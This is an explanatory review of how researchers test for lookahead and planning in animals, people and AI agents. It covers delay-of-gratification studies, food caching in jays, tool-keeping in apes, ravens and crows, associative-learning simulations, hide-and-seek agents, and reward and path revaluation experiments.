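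Trust seems to affect waiting. Miller and colleagues report that children wait less time in unreliable surroundings, and *Familiarity with the experimenter* suggests that ravens and crows may also consider how reliable the experimenter is. In *Social influences on delayed gratification in New Caledonian crows and Eurasian jays*, the jays changed their choices when another bird was present, while the crows kept waiting for the better food. A jay that gives up a delayed reward may therefore be considering both the reward and the competitor.

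### Asking language models about time

Researchers can put such choices to a language model in writing. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) describes using language models to generate large sets of test questions, including some about preferring a smaller reward sooner to a larger one later.

*EconEvals* (2025) measures the preference more finely than earlier work. Models chose between money now and more money after a delay of one month to five years. The later sum rose in small steps, and the point at which a model switched to waiting gave its implied interest rate. For example, a model that chooses $100 now over $104 in a year, but would wait for $106, has an implied rate of about 5%. A separate check gave the model an interest rate to use, to test whether it could do the calculation regardless of its own preference.

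In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found that models discounted the future much less than people did. The models' discount rates (k) were below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. If the delay is in days, $100 in a month is worth about $72 now at the human rate and at least $87 at the models' rates.

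These preferences shift easily. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options when the prompt encouraged a focus on the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a vector to the activations of a small model, Qwen3-4B, and made long-term answers about 3.4 times as likely relative to short-term ones. They call this evidence suggestive. It fits the view that the weight a model gives to later rewards can change separately from its knowledge of cause and effect.

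These questions state both rewards and both delays, so the model does not have to work out that waiting brings the larger sum. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also used harder questions with a deadline. The model could choose $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B still chose the larger sum 47–53% of the time. Its choice depended mostly on the order of the options and hardly at all on the size of the reward. Among the 29 other models, only leading commercial ones, including Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly 95–100% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so by using a simple two-way rule that failed at longer deadlines. This test can expose a model that ignores when a reward arrives, but a model can pass by comparing two dates in the prompt.

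### Making language models wait

A model may not act on the preference it states. This gap is hard to measure because the result depends on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values that models endorse in the abstract with their choices in concrete scenarios. The values and choices matched much more closely when models could give a neutral answer to the abstract questions. But when models could give a neutral answer in the scenarios, many did so consistently, and the correlation fell to near zero or below. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required twenty models to perform the tasks they chose, so their choices had consequences, but it did not test delayed rewards.

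*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can have one treat now or more later. At each of 20 steps, a model replied either that it was waiting or that it was eating the marshmallow. Eating earned 1 point and ended the run, while waiting to the end earned 2. Eight models, mostly small or older ones, waited to the end in 82.4% of 84,540 runs.

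A program that ignored the future and ate with a 1% chance at every step would also finish about 82% of its runs. The models were not choosing in exactly this way, since 6.2% ate at the first step and the risk was low afterwards, but the comparison shows that the overall figure is weak evidence of lookahead. The rules also stated what waiting would earn, and the original test is so famous that the models had probably learned the approved answer in training.

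At any given step, the odds of eating were 8.65 times as high for models prompted to play a child as for models prompted to play an adult. A companion study, *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026), found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite finished 75.9% of its runs overall, but nearly all of them when the prompt assigned neither an age nor an attitude to sweets. Much of the model's impatience therefore came from the role it was assigned.

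The models also wrote down their thoughts before eating. Bogdanov and colleagues classed 37.4% of these explanations as impulse or craving and 34.4% as weighing costs against benefits. Taken at face value, the models in the second group considered both outcomes and still chose the smaller reward. But the explanations also varied with the assigned role. Models playing a child mostly cited impulse, and those playing an older person mostly cited costs and benefits. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore study the explanations as behaviour and do not assume that they reveal what caused the choice.

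### Investing in the future without foresight

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a learning agent would give up reward now to improve its later situation. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. It can cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both moves:

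| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting earns it half a point more now than cooperating but lowers its reward in the next round by a full point. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per round, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. The next-round point is discounted by γ, so cooperating gives the higher total discounted reward when γ is above 0.5.

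Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0 so that the learner would care only about its present reward. It should therefore have defected, and they counted cooperation as a failure. Learners trained by a standard method almost never cooperated. But learners often cooperated in large populations with population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Those that had been cooperating were already in the better situation, so they scored higher and the procedure copied them.

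Some agents learned to cooperate without any such selection. Krueger and colleagues also trained agents, again with γ = 0, by Q-learning, which keeps a cached value for each action. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time. If both previous moves had been equally common, defecting would have averaged 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the agent tended to repeat its previous move, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating, which earned 0, and defected after defecting, which earned −0.5. This sometimes kept the two cached values close, and cooperation persisted.

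None of these agents could have looked ahead, though many learners in the population experiments behaved as if they were giving up immediate reward for a larger one later. Each learner's policy was a single number, its probability of defecting, and the learner did not observe its own previous move.

Krueger and colleagues moved learners between copies of the environment to remove the incentive to cooperate, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever learner came next. Cooperation fell to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, but still reached 20% in small populations with very frequent selection.

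### A delay test with an unrehearsed payoff

Waiting for a larger reward is evidence of lookahead only if the agent has no stored value for waiting. The link between waiting and the reward must be new to the agent, and the agent must have to infer it on its own.

Suppose an agent can take 3 points now or join a queue. Separate notices give the number of stages in the queue, the length of each stage and the reward at the end, but none gives the total delay. The designer first estimates the agent's discount factor from simple choices with known delays. If the factor is 0.95 per step, the agent should wait 15 steps for 10 points, because their discounted value is 4.63, but it should not wait 30 steps, because the value falls to 2.15.

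A 15-step queue can have five stages of three steps or one stage of 15, and a 30-step queue can have ten stages of three or two of 15. The agent can't choose correctly from the number of stages or their length alone, so it has to combine them. In another version, a short queue ends at an empty counter, which helps identify an agent that has only learned to prefer short waits. Each agent should face each layout once, before any feedback, and the story should not resemble the marshmallow test.

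The agent also needs good reason to trust the notices, such as similar notices having proved accurate in unrelated tasks. If it never waits, the designer can raise the reward. Even an agent with γ = 0.90 should wait 20 steps for 100 points, because they are worth 12.2 points to it now. An agent that still takes the 3 points may be even less patient, may doubt that the reward will come, or may not have connected the queue with the reward. Directly offering the same reward after the same stated delay can help separate these explanations. If the agent accepts that offer but refuses the queue, impatience is unlikely to be the reason.

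## What does preparing for a later need show?

A preparatory action, such as packing an umbrella on a dry morning, is useful only for a later need. Preparing is harder than waiting because the agent has to do more than hold back. It has to choose, from all the actions available now, the one that suits a situation it is not yet in.

The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed the best-known test of preparation, the spoon test, and named it after an Estonian children's story in which a girl dreams of a party where the guests are eating chocolate pudding. She can't have any because she has no spoon, so the next night she takes one to bed. As Pendleton and Clayton (2026) explain in *Time in mind*, a person passes such a test by remembering a particular past event, imagining a future one and acting now to be ready for it. Tulving also required the need to arise in a different place or context. The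 usual laboratory version is simpler. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, describe it as a single choice among several objects, only one of which will solve a later problem.

Some psychologists have doubted that any other animal can do what the girl did. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, as Zentall (2025) states it in *Episodic memory in animals?*, is that nonhuman animals cannot anticipate and act on a need they do not currently have. Under this hypothesis, a hungry animal may work towards food, but a well-fed one would not prepare for tomorrow's hunger.

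Preparing for a later need is separate from lookahead. A hungry rat that works out a route to food is looking ahead to meet a need it already has. A bird that stores food every autumn because of an inherited urge is preparing for a later need, but it may not be working out anything. Evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is therefore evidence of lookahead only if inherited and learned tendencies cannot explain the behaviour.

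### Storing food for breakfast

Jays hide food and dig it up later. Biologists call this caching, which is unrelated to cached values. In 2007, Raby and colleagues tested whether California scrub-jays would use caching to prepare for a morning without food. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. On each of six consecutive days, a bird had access to one of two compartments. For the first two hours of the day, one compartment contained food and the other did not. After that, the bird could eat freely. On the sixth evening, it could hide food in both compartments, for the only time in the experiment.

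According to Pendleton and Clayton, the second of whom also took part in the original study, the birds hid an average of about 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and about 5.4 in the other. They were not hungry at the time. Until that evening they had received only powdered food, which they could not store, so no earlier success could have taught them where to store food. With eight birds, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The reported statistics imply a standard deviation of about 10 items in the difference between compartments, so individual birds varied a great deal. In a second experiment, each compartment offered a different breakfast food, and the birds preferred to store in each one the food it usually lacked.

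The main strength of this design is its single storing session, which gave Raby's scrub-jays no earlier round to learn from. Cheke and Clayton (2011), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) overcome their current desires*, tested the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis more directly by making the birds' present and future desires conflict. A bird that has eaten its fill of one food wants less of that food but still wants others, so an experimenter can control what it wants when it stores food and when it recovers it. The jays stored what they would want later, but they stored and recovered food several times. As Amodio and colleagues point out, a jay that recovered a welcome item in the first round could have remembered hiding it, learned that this choice was rewarded, and repeated it in later rounds.

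A simpler rule could explain what the scrub-jays did. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that jays tend to store a food in places where they have not found it before. Spreading each type of food widely would help protect their stores from a thief that raids only one type. Wild American crows do something similar when they carry walnuts up to two kilometres from the tree before hiding them. Amodio and colleagues proposed a mechanism for this idea, which is called compensatory caching. The bird keeps a weight for each combination of place and food, and finding the food there lowers the weight. When the bird has food to hide, it favours the places with the highest weights for that food. In Raby's experiment, a bird with this mechanism would favour the compartment without breakfast, even if it had no expectation about the next morning.

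Amodio and colleagues designed a schedule on which planning and compensatory caching predict opposite choices, and tested it on Eurasian jays. The compartment changed in a three-day cycle, while food alternated with no food from one day to the next. For half of the birds, the schedule looked like this, with the pattern continued for three more days:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
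|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compartment | A | B | C | A | B | C | A | B | C | A | B | C |
| Food | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |

On day 9, the birds could hide food in all three compartments. B had contained food only once in three visits, so a bird following the compensatory rule should store the most food there. But if the pattern continued, only B would have food on the next visit, so a bird that planned from the pattern should favour A, or both A and C.

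The jays did neither and spread their items about evenly. One bird on this schedule put nine items in A and eight in each of the others. When Amodio and colleagues compared statistical models of the choices, an even spread had a probability of 0.72, compensatory caching 0.16 and planning 0.002. In an earlier experiment that alternated two types of food, the birds' individual food preferences explained their choices best, and the compartments made no difference.

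These results do not show that Eurasian jays cannot plan. Each experiment ended with a single test of six birds, which had spent only 15 minutes in a compartment on each visit, compared with two hours in Raby's study. To predict where food would be missing, the birds also had to combine two cycles that they had seen for only nine days. A jay could miss this pattern and still be able to look ahead using a simpler one. Amodio and colleagues conclude only that their results are inconsistent with very large effects of either kind.

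In *No evidence for future planning in Canada jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, Martin, Martin and colleagues (2021) followed the original procedure more closely. Their Canada jays stored food where it had usually been available, the opposite of what the scrub-jays did. The researchers suggest re-evaluating whether complex cognition explains how jays store food.

A stored rule could produce each of these patterns, whether the rule is to hide food where the animal has found none, to hide it where the animal has found some, or to spread it evenly. Among food-storage studies, the scrub-jay result remains the best evidence of planning, but it comes from eight birds, and Amodio and colleagues call for a replication.

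### Keeping a tool for later

Jays may have inherited rules about where to hide food, but an inherited rule is less likely to explain a choice between a plastic tube and a hook. In 2006, Mulcahy and Call gave bonobos and orangutans a version of the spoon test with such objects. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) describes the procedure step by step.

The apes first practiced inserting a tube into an apparatus to get a reward, for at least 11 trials. In the test, they chose among the tube and three objects that would not work, while the apparatus was visible but out of reach. The experimenters then led them to a waiting room and cleared away whatever they had left behind. An hour later, the apes could return to the apparatus, and those that had taken the tube could use it. A second experiment lengthened the wait to 14 hours, and a third used a hook for reaching a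 bottle. Overall, the apes took the correct tool more often than the 25% expected from guessing.

Mulcahy and Call also tried to rule out simple learning. In a fourth experiment, two new apes earned a reward for bringing back the hook, but they did not have to use it. If apes merely learned that carrying the hook brings food, they should have done as well as before. They returned with it only 2 of 16 times, and Mulcahy and Call concluded that the apes in the other experiments had planned. Lind objects that learning would also be harder in the fourth experiment, because using the hook had never produced the reward and a long gap separated picking it up from getting the food. A learning account would therefore also predict poor performance.

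In 2017, Kabadayi and Osvath gave ravens two similar tasks: dropping a stone into an apparatus to get food, and handing a bottle cap to a human. The ravens practised at least eight times with the stone and 35 times with the cap. They also spent five minutes with useless objects and got nothing for handling them. They then chose an object and could use it 15 minutes later, or 17 hours later in one experiment. In two further experiments, they could also choose a small piece of food to eat at once, but they mostly chose the stone or the cap instead.

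In both studies, the animals had used the correct object to get food before the first test. They continued to get food with it in the same way throughout the tests, except in the apes' fourth experiment.

### How a tool becomes attractive

Lind asked whether this history of reward could explain the choices on its own. He used a learning model from Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, which has two update equations:

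Δv(S→B) = α · [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α · [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

In these equations, an animal in situation S does B and ends up in situation S′. The learned value of doing B in S is v(S→B), and the learned value of being in S is w(S). The inborn value of the next situation is u(S′), which is high for food and zero for a piece of plastic. The learning rate α sets how much each experience changes the stored values. Both equations move a stored value towards the total value of the next situation.

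The second equation represents conditioned reinforcement, which passed value back from room B to the junction in the maze example. Enquist and colleagues relate it to dynamic programming, which finds the best sequence of actions but needs complete knowledge of the environment and extensive computation. The learning model approximates that result through repetition.

A raven practising with a stone tool sees the tool, takes it, reaches the apparatus, uses the tool and gets food. Suppose the learning rate is 0.2, the food is worth 6, all learned values start at 0 and actions carry no penalty.

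On the first run, the raven takes the tool and reaches the apparatus. The apparatus has no inborn value and no learned value yet, so the tool's value stays at 0. The raven then uses the tool and gets the food, which raises the value of the apparatus by 0.2 × (6 − 0) = 1.2.

On the second run, taking the tool leads to an apparatus worth 1.2. The value of the tool rises by 0.2 × (1.2 − 0) = 0.24. When the food arrives, the value of the apparatus rises by 0.2 × (6 − 1.2) = 0.96, to 2.16.

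| Completed runs | Value of the apparatus | Value of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 4.99 | 2.98 |
| 35 | 6.00 | 5.98 |

If the score for taking the tool also starts at 0, it changes in the same way, because it moves towards the same total. The tool has become attractive even though the raven has not imagined the apparatus, the food or any later moment.

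In the model, these scores determine how likely the animal is to choose each action. The probability of doing B is

e^(β·v(S→B)) / Σ e^(β·v(S→B′)),

where the sum covers all the available actions and a higher β makes the animal stick more closely to the best one. Lind set β to 1. If the choice is between the tool and three objects with scores of 0, the raven takes the tool 30% of the time after two runs, barely more often than by guessing. After eight runs, it takes the tool 87% of the time.

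Lind's simulations were more detailed than this example. All action scores started at 1, most actions carried a small penalty, and the simulated ravens handled the useless objects five times without reward before the test. Each simulation put 500 simulated animals through the real experiment's training and test schedule.

The simulated animals preferred the correct objects, as the real animals had, and their results also matched in several details. The ravens did better than the apes, who had practised less and had no unrewarded time with the useless objects. The apes improved over the first two experiments and did worse when the task switched to the hook. The ravens rarely took the small piece of food. They made almost no errors when they could use the chosen object immediately, and somewhat more when they had to wait with the food on offer.

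The simulations matched other results less well. The real ravens did better with the stone than the simulated ones did, and their performance with the bottle cap fell more sharply when they had to wait with food on offer. In the fourth ape experiment, the simulated apes took the hook more often than the real ones. Lind also had to choose starting values without knowing what the animals had learned before the study, so he does not claim an exact numerical match.

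The delay is not much of a problem for this explanation. The learned values are long-term memories, and Lind remarks that a raven trained to hand over tokens does not forget how a day later. The bird takes the object before the delay because the learned value of doing so is already high. When the delay ends, the object and the apparatus are in front of it again and prompt the rest of the sequence. The bird never has to connect its choice with what will happen 17 hours later.

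Lind then removed w from the model, which left only the first equation without its conditioned value:

Δv(S→B) = α · [u(S′) − v(S→B)]

This version failed. Using the tool still leads directly to food, so the score for that action rises. But taking the tool leads only to the apparatus, which has an inborn value of 0, so the score for taking the tool falls from its starting value of 1 towards 0, however often food follows one step later. The small piece of food has an inborn value of 2, so the simulated ravens increasingly took the food instead. Researchers who test animals only against this simple kind of learning can easily rule it out and conclude that the animals planned. Lind argues that researchers using such tests have often rejected associative learning too soon.

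The simulation shows that cached values are enough to produce most of these results. It does not show that the apes and ravens relied on them, and Lind concludes only that one can't rule this out. Osvath and Kabadayi define flexible planning as making decisions about "futures outside one's current sensory scope" in areas where the animal has no inborn predisposition. Lind points out that his model meets this definition even though it cannot simulate alternative outcomes. An agent that selects steps reactively can therefore pass a test built on that definition.

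### A different tool for each apparatus

Lind's explanation works only if the correct object has a higher stored value than the rest. If several tools have earned food, an animal that stores a single value for each tool can't use those values to choose the one it needs today. Boeckle and colleagues cite a 2018 study of children that used this idea. The children saw a problem and then chose between two objects of high value, only one of which would solve it. Children under five chose at chance, even though they remembered which problem they had seen. Some of the children who pass ordinary spoon tests may therefore be choosing an object they have learned to like.

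Boeckle and colleagues built a version of this test for New Caledonian crows. Their team included supporters and critics of earlier claims about planning in animals, and they registered the method in advance. The crows learned to use three tools, each for a different apparatus. A stick pushed meat out of a tube, a stone released food from a platform, and a hook worked a dispenser.

The crows then learned the order of events, using only the tube. They saw the baited tube for one minute and moved to the next compartment. Five minutes later, they could choose one of five objects: the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball or a small piece of apple. Ten minutes after that, they could return to the tube with whatever they had chosen. On some trials, the tube held apple and the tray offered meat, so the best choice was the meat. Four of the nine crows that started training passed this stage.

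In each test trial, a crow saw either the platform or the dispenser. The stone was correct for the platform and the hook for the dispenser. The stick, which had earned the most food in the preceding stage, was wrong for both. Each crow had five trials with each apparatus. The four crows scored 9, 7, 7 and 3 out of 10; choosing at random among the five objects would average 2.

Random picking among five options is easy to beat, because the crows never chose the ball or the apple. Boeckle and colleagues repeated the analysis with three options, and the same three crows were still above chance. But simple rules can also do better than random picking. A crow that always takes the stone scores 5. A crow that has noticed that the stick no longer works and guesses between the other two also scores 5 on average, and has about a 17% chance of scoring 7 or more. The chance that at least three of four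 such crows would score that high is only about 2%, so this explanation is unlikely for the group, although it could account for one bird with a score of 7.

Because the platform and the dispenser alternated from trial to trial, a crow could also have got nearly every trial right by switching between the stone and the hook, without considering the apparatus. There is no sign that the crows did this, and their scores did not improve significantly during the test, as they might have if the crows were learning the pattern. A random trial order would have ruled out this strategy.

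Boeckle and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot completely rule out associative learning. For example, the crows might have used their memory of the apparatus as a cue. During training, they had learned which tool worked in each apparatus, sometimes with the tool and apparatus in neighbouring compartments. They could have stored a separate score for each combination, such as a high score for taking the stone after seeing the platform. In Lind's equations, the situation S would then include both the stone and a recent memory of the platform. The crow would have to hold that memory for five minutes but would not have to work out that it was about to return to the platform.

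Boeckle and colleagues think the gaps in time make this explanation less likely, because the crows had never gone through the whole sequence with the stone or the hook. They propose a control that would test the explanation more directly, but they did not run it. After the crow has seen the apparatus, the experimenter would remove or destroy it in front of the crow, then offer the same five objects. If the memory of the platform triggers the choice, the crow should still take the stone, but if the crow chooses the stone because it expects to use it later, it should now take the apple, since the stone no longer has a use.

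The result would be most informative on the first trial, before a crow could learn that using a tool brings no reward once the experimenter has taken the apparatus away. Even then, a crow might take the apple only because the removal upset or distracted it. Another trial in which the experimenter removed an unrelated object of similar size would help check this.

### Hide-and-seek

AI agents trained by reward can also learn to prepare, and in their case researchers know the training history. An early example is OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2020), in which teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders earned points while out of the seekers' sight. During the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and neither team earned anything.

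The hiders learned to use this time to push boxes into doorways and lock them there. The seekers then learned to move a ramp up to the walls and climb over. In response, the hiders began to take the ramps into their shelter, or lock them in place, before the seekers could move. Hiders have no direct use for a ramp, and securing one earns them no immediate reward. It helps them only by keeping the seekers from using the ramp later in the game.

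The hiders had reached this stage after more than a hundred million games, though in a single game they might appear to foresee the seekers' next move. Training repeatedly strengthened actions that led to better results than expected, including actions taken long before the points arrived. Lind's argument therefore applies here with less guesswork than it does to ravens. Locking the ramps had regularly preceded successful hiding, so a stored tendency to lock them would be enough to produce the behaviour. The agents had a form of memory and may have computed more than that, but the behaviour does not require it.

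The layouts changed from game to game, and the hiders chose boxes and doorways that fitted each room, so they weren't following a fixed list of movements. They could still have been using a general response such as "if a ramp is loose, secure it", which works in every layout that has ramps. Baker and colleagues also retrained the agents on five other tasks with similar objects, and experience of hide-and-seek helped in some but not others. However, retraining gives an agent new feedback, so these results are little evidence of whether it could prepare for an unfamiliar need on its first attempt.

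A more direct test would place trained hiders in a room whose walls are visibly too high for the ramps. Securing a ramp would waste time that the hiders could spend blocking the doorways. Hiders that acted on a stored tendency would still secure the ramps, while hiders that worked out what the seekers could do with the ramps would ignore them. The hiders would need earlier experience of high walls, outside hide-and-seek, to know that a ramp was too short.

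### Habits and fitted preparations

A language-model agent that copies a file before editing it is also preparing, since the copy preserves the work if the edit goes wrong. But programmers often make backups, and a model trained on their code and instructions could have learned the habit from them. The upcoming edit may be enough to prompt the copy, without the agent considering what could go wrong.

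The same applies to gathering information early. An agent that lists a folder's contents before doing anything else may do so because it will need the list later, or because it starts every task that way. Similarly, the language model in Arghal and colleagues' grids sometimes collected useless keys. Even when it fetched a key for a locked door, it may have been reacting to the sight of the door rather than working out that it would need the key later.

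A backup made out of habit is not evidence that the agent looked ahead when it made the copy. The habit is still useful, because copying a file takes little time and trying to predict every possible accident would waste it. The habit may even reflect the foresight of the programmers who first adopted it. One way to test for habit is to give the agent a file that it knows it cannot damage, for instance because the system automatically saves every earlier version. An agent that still makes a copy is probably following a habit, although it may also distrust the system.

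Stronger evidence would come from a preparation that fits one unfamiliar need and would be useless for others. Suppose an agent has to pass a collection of recordings through five stages. The second stage permanently erases the recordings' original order, dates, speakers' names and file sizes. Before it starts, the agent can save only one of these details. The fifth stage needs exactly one of them, and an invented procedure that the agent can read about in advance determines which.

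As with the crows' tools, each detail is correct in one version of the task and useless in the other three. Before the agent chooses, the versions differ only in their description of the fifth stage. An agent that always saves the dates would succeed in a quarter of the versions. An agent that guesses on 20 such tasks, with the correct detail chosen at random each time, has about a 1.4% chance of getting at least 10 right. The score depends only on what the agent saves, and the agent sees no results until it has finished all the tasks.

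The description must let the agent work out which detail it will need without naming that detail. If it says that the fifth stage needs the dates, the agent can respond to the word, just as an agent in a maze can follow a note telling it to turn right. Instead, one document could say that the fifth stage sorts recordings by "band", and another could explain that a recording's band depends on how many days passed since the previous recording. The agent would have to combine the two to find out that it needs the dates. Because the procedure is invented, the agent is less likely to get the answer from a stored link between that kind of work and that kind of detail.

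This test can easily include the control that Boeckle and colleagues proposed. In some versions, the documents show that the fifth stage will not run, and the agent can take a small bonus instead of saving a detail. An agent that prepares for the fifth stage should take the bonus, while one that saves details only because they are about to disappear will still save a detail.

If the agent saves the wrong detail, the designer can then ask it which detail the fifth stage needs, with the same documents available. A wrong answer suggests that the agent could not work this out from the documents. A correct answer shows that it could when asked, but had not done so, or had not acted on it, when choosing what to save.

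## Does the choice change when a distant reward or path changes?

An agent that relies on stored scores can appear to look ahead only until the world changes, so a revaluation test introduces a change. After the agent has learned a task, the tester changes a distant reward or path and lets the agent find out about it without making the first choice again. The tester then evaluates the agent's first choice on its next attempt, before that choice can produce new feedback.

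### Levers and mazes

Psychologists developed these tests with rats. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them a second kind for free. They then put the rats off one of the foods by following it with an injection that made them ill. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but it no longer produced food. Rats pressed less if they had come to dislike the food they had worked for than if they had come to dislike the free food.

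This procedure is called outcome devaluation. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone does not explain the difference. Pressing produced nothing during the test, so the rats also couldn't learn then that it now led to something unpleasant. In the learning model that Lind applied to ravens, the score for pressing would have stayed at its trained value.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe a version with two levers that earn pellets of different flavours. A general loss of appetite would affect both levers equally, so it can't explain why a rat avoids only the one whose pellet has lost its value. They also report that animals respond to devaluation at first but can stop responding after extensive practice, which researchers have interpreted as a shift to cached values. A devaluation result from one stage of training may therefore not hold later.

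A 1930 maze experiment by Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik separated learning the layout from learning where the reward is. Some rats explored the maze for ten days without finding food at the end. Food appeared there on the eleventh day, and by the next day these rats made about as few errors as rats that had found food from the start. Tolman called this latent learning, because the rats had learned the layout before they had any use for it. If value spread back only one place per trip, as in the two-room maze, a single meal could not have improved choices near the entrance so quickly.

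A second maze tested a change of path. It had a short, a medium and a long route to the food, and the short and medium routes shared their last stretch. Rats had learned to prefer the short route, and to take the medium one when a block closed the short one near its start. Tolman and Honzik then put the block in the shared stretch. Rats that ran into it on the short route mostly went back and took the long route, without trying the medium one first. If they had followed their stored preferences, they would have taken the medium route, which had always worked when the short one was closed.

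### The two rooms after a change

The two-room maze illustrates which decision methods can be detected by changing a distant reward and which by changing a path. Before any change, every agent goes right through the corridor to get the 10 points in room B, except the agent that follows immediate cues.

Suppose the tester empties room B and puts the agent directly into it, so that the agent finds no points there. The cached value of a right turn is still 8.1, because the agent has not turned right since the change, and it goes right again. An agent with a successor representation multiplies its stored state predictions by what each place is now worth. For the junction, the corridor and room B, this gives

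1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 0 = 0.

A left turn is still worth 0.9, so this agent goes left. According to *Reward Bases*, the method's main convenience is that an agent that has stored the matrix M can recalculate every value at once when the rewards change. The lookahead agent follows the path to an empty room and also goes left.

Now suppose that room B keeps its 10 points, but the tester locks the corridor's far door. The tester puts the agent in the corridor, where it finds that the door won't open. This experience corrects the successor predictions stored for the corridor. The predictions for a right turn at the junction are a separate set of entries, which the agent updates by walking from the junction, and it has not done so. They still include 0.81 for room B, so the sum is

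1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1,

and the agent goes right, towards a room it can't enter. Lookahead puts the path together from single moves, including the one that no longer works, and finds that a right turn earns nothing.

| Situation | Left turn | Right turn, cached value | Right turn, successor representation | Right turn, lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original maze | 0.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
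| Room B emptied | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Far door locked | 0.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |

Devaluation and latent learning both involve a changed reward, so a successor representation could account for either. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) point out in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* that most of the behaviour researchers had taken as evidence of lookahead was of this kind. Tolman and Honzik's blocked maze is the strongest evidence of the three because it changed the path.

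### How people respond to each change

Momennejad and colleagues tested people with both kinds of change. In their first experiment, participants watched two sequences of three images, each ending in a reward, and rated which first image led to the larger reward. They then saw the sequences again from the second image onwards, and did not see the first images again until the final rating. In some games the two rewards had swapped places, and in others the links between the second and third images had swapped, so each second image now led to the end of the other sequence. After either change, the other first image led to the larger reward.

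*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* reports that the 58 participants in the analysis revised their ratings significantly more after a reward change than after a path change, though researchers had traditionally treated the two changes as measures of the same ability. Participants did revise their ratings after a path change, but they took longer to answer in that condition. Their ratings did not shift significantly in control games, where nothing changed.

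A lookahead agent that learned about rewards faster than about paths could show the same difference. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, a later study with the same kinds of change, included a simulation of such an agent, with learning rates of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for paths. Momennejad and colleagues addressed this explanation in their second experiment, in which participants chose their way through the rooms of a castle. The first room led to two middle rooms, and each of those led to rooms with rewards.

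In a third condition, the experiment changed only a reward, but this also changed the best route through a middle room. Suppose a participant has always taken the second exit from the left middle room because it led to a larger reward. A large new reward then appears in the room behind the first exit. A successor representation's stored predictions for turning left at the start include almost no visits to that room, so the new reward is multiplied by a number close to zero. An agent using these predictions would therefore miss the change, even though it had learned the new reward. A lookahead agent that learns about rewards quickly would not miss it.

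People found this third condition about as hard as the path change. The reported regression estimates imply that the odds of switching to the better first choice were about 2.2 times as high after the simple reward change as after the path change, and about 1.9 times as high as in the third condition. The difference between the path change and the third condition was not significant. Even after a path change, the odds of switching were about ten times as high as when nothing had changed.

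Momennejad and colleagues got the best fit to these results by combining a successor representation with lookahead. No single method fits them, because cached values would have produced no switching in any condition, a successor representation would have produced switching only after the simple reward change, and lookahead would have produced it equally in all three conditions.

They also mention that a person might pass the path test by replaying remembered events after learning about the change, and using them to correct the stored predictions for the first room before making the choice. The choice itself would then be reactive. People answered more slowly after path changes, which suggests that they did some of the computation while choosing, but uncertainty can also slow an answer. A tester could vary the time between the discovery and the choice, or fill it with another demanding task.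 If switching depends on having free time before the choice, replay is the more likely explanation.

### The two-step task

After each change in a revaluation test, only the agent's first choice is informative, because feedback from it can influence later choices. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that can reveal lookahead's influence over a long series of trials.

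A player first presses a left or a right key. The left key leads to a red screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, and the right key does the reverse. On each screen, the player chooses between two options that may give a reward. According to *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, each option's chance of giving a reward drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning.

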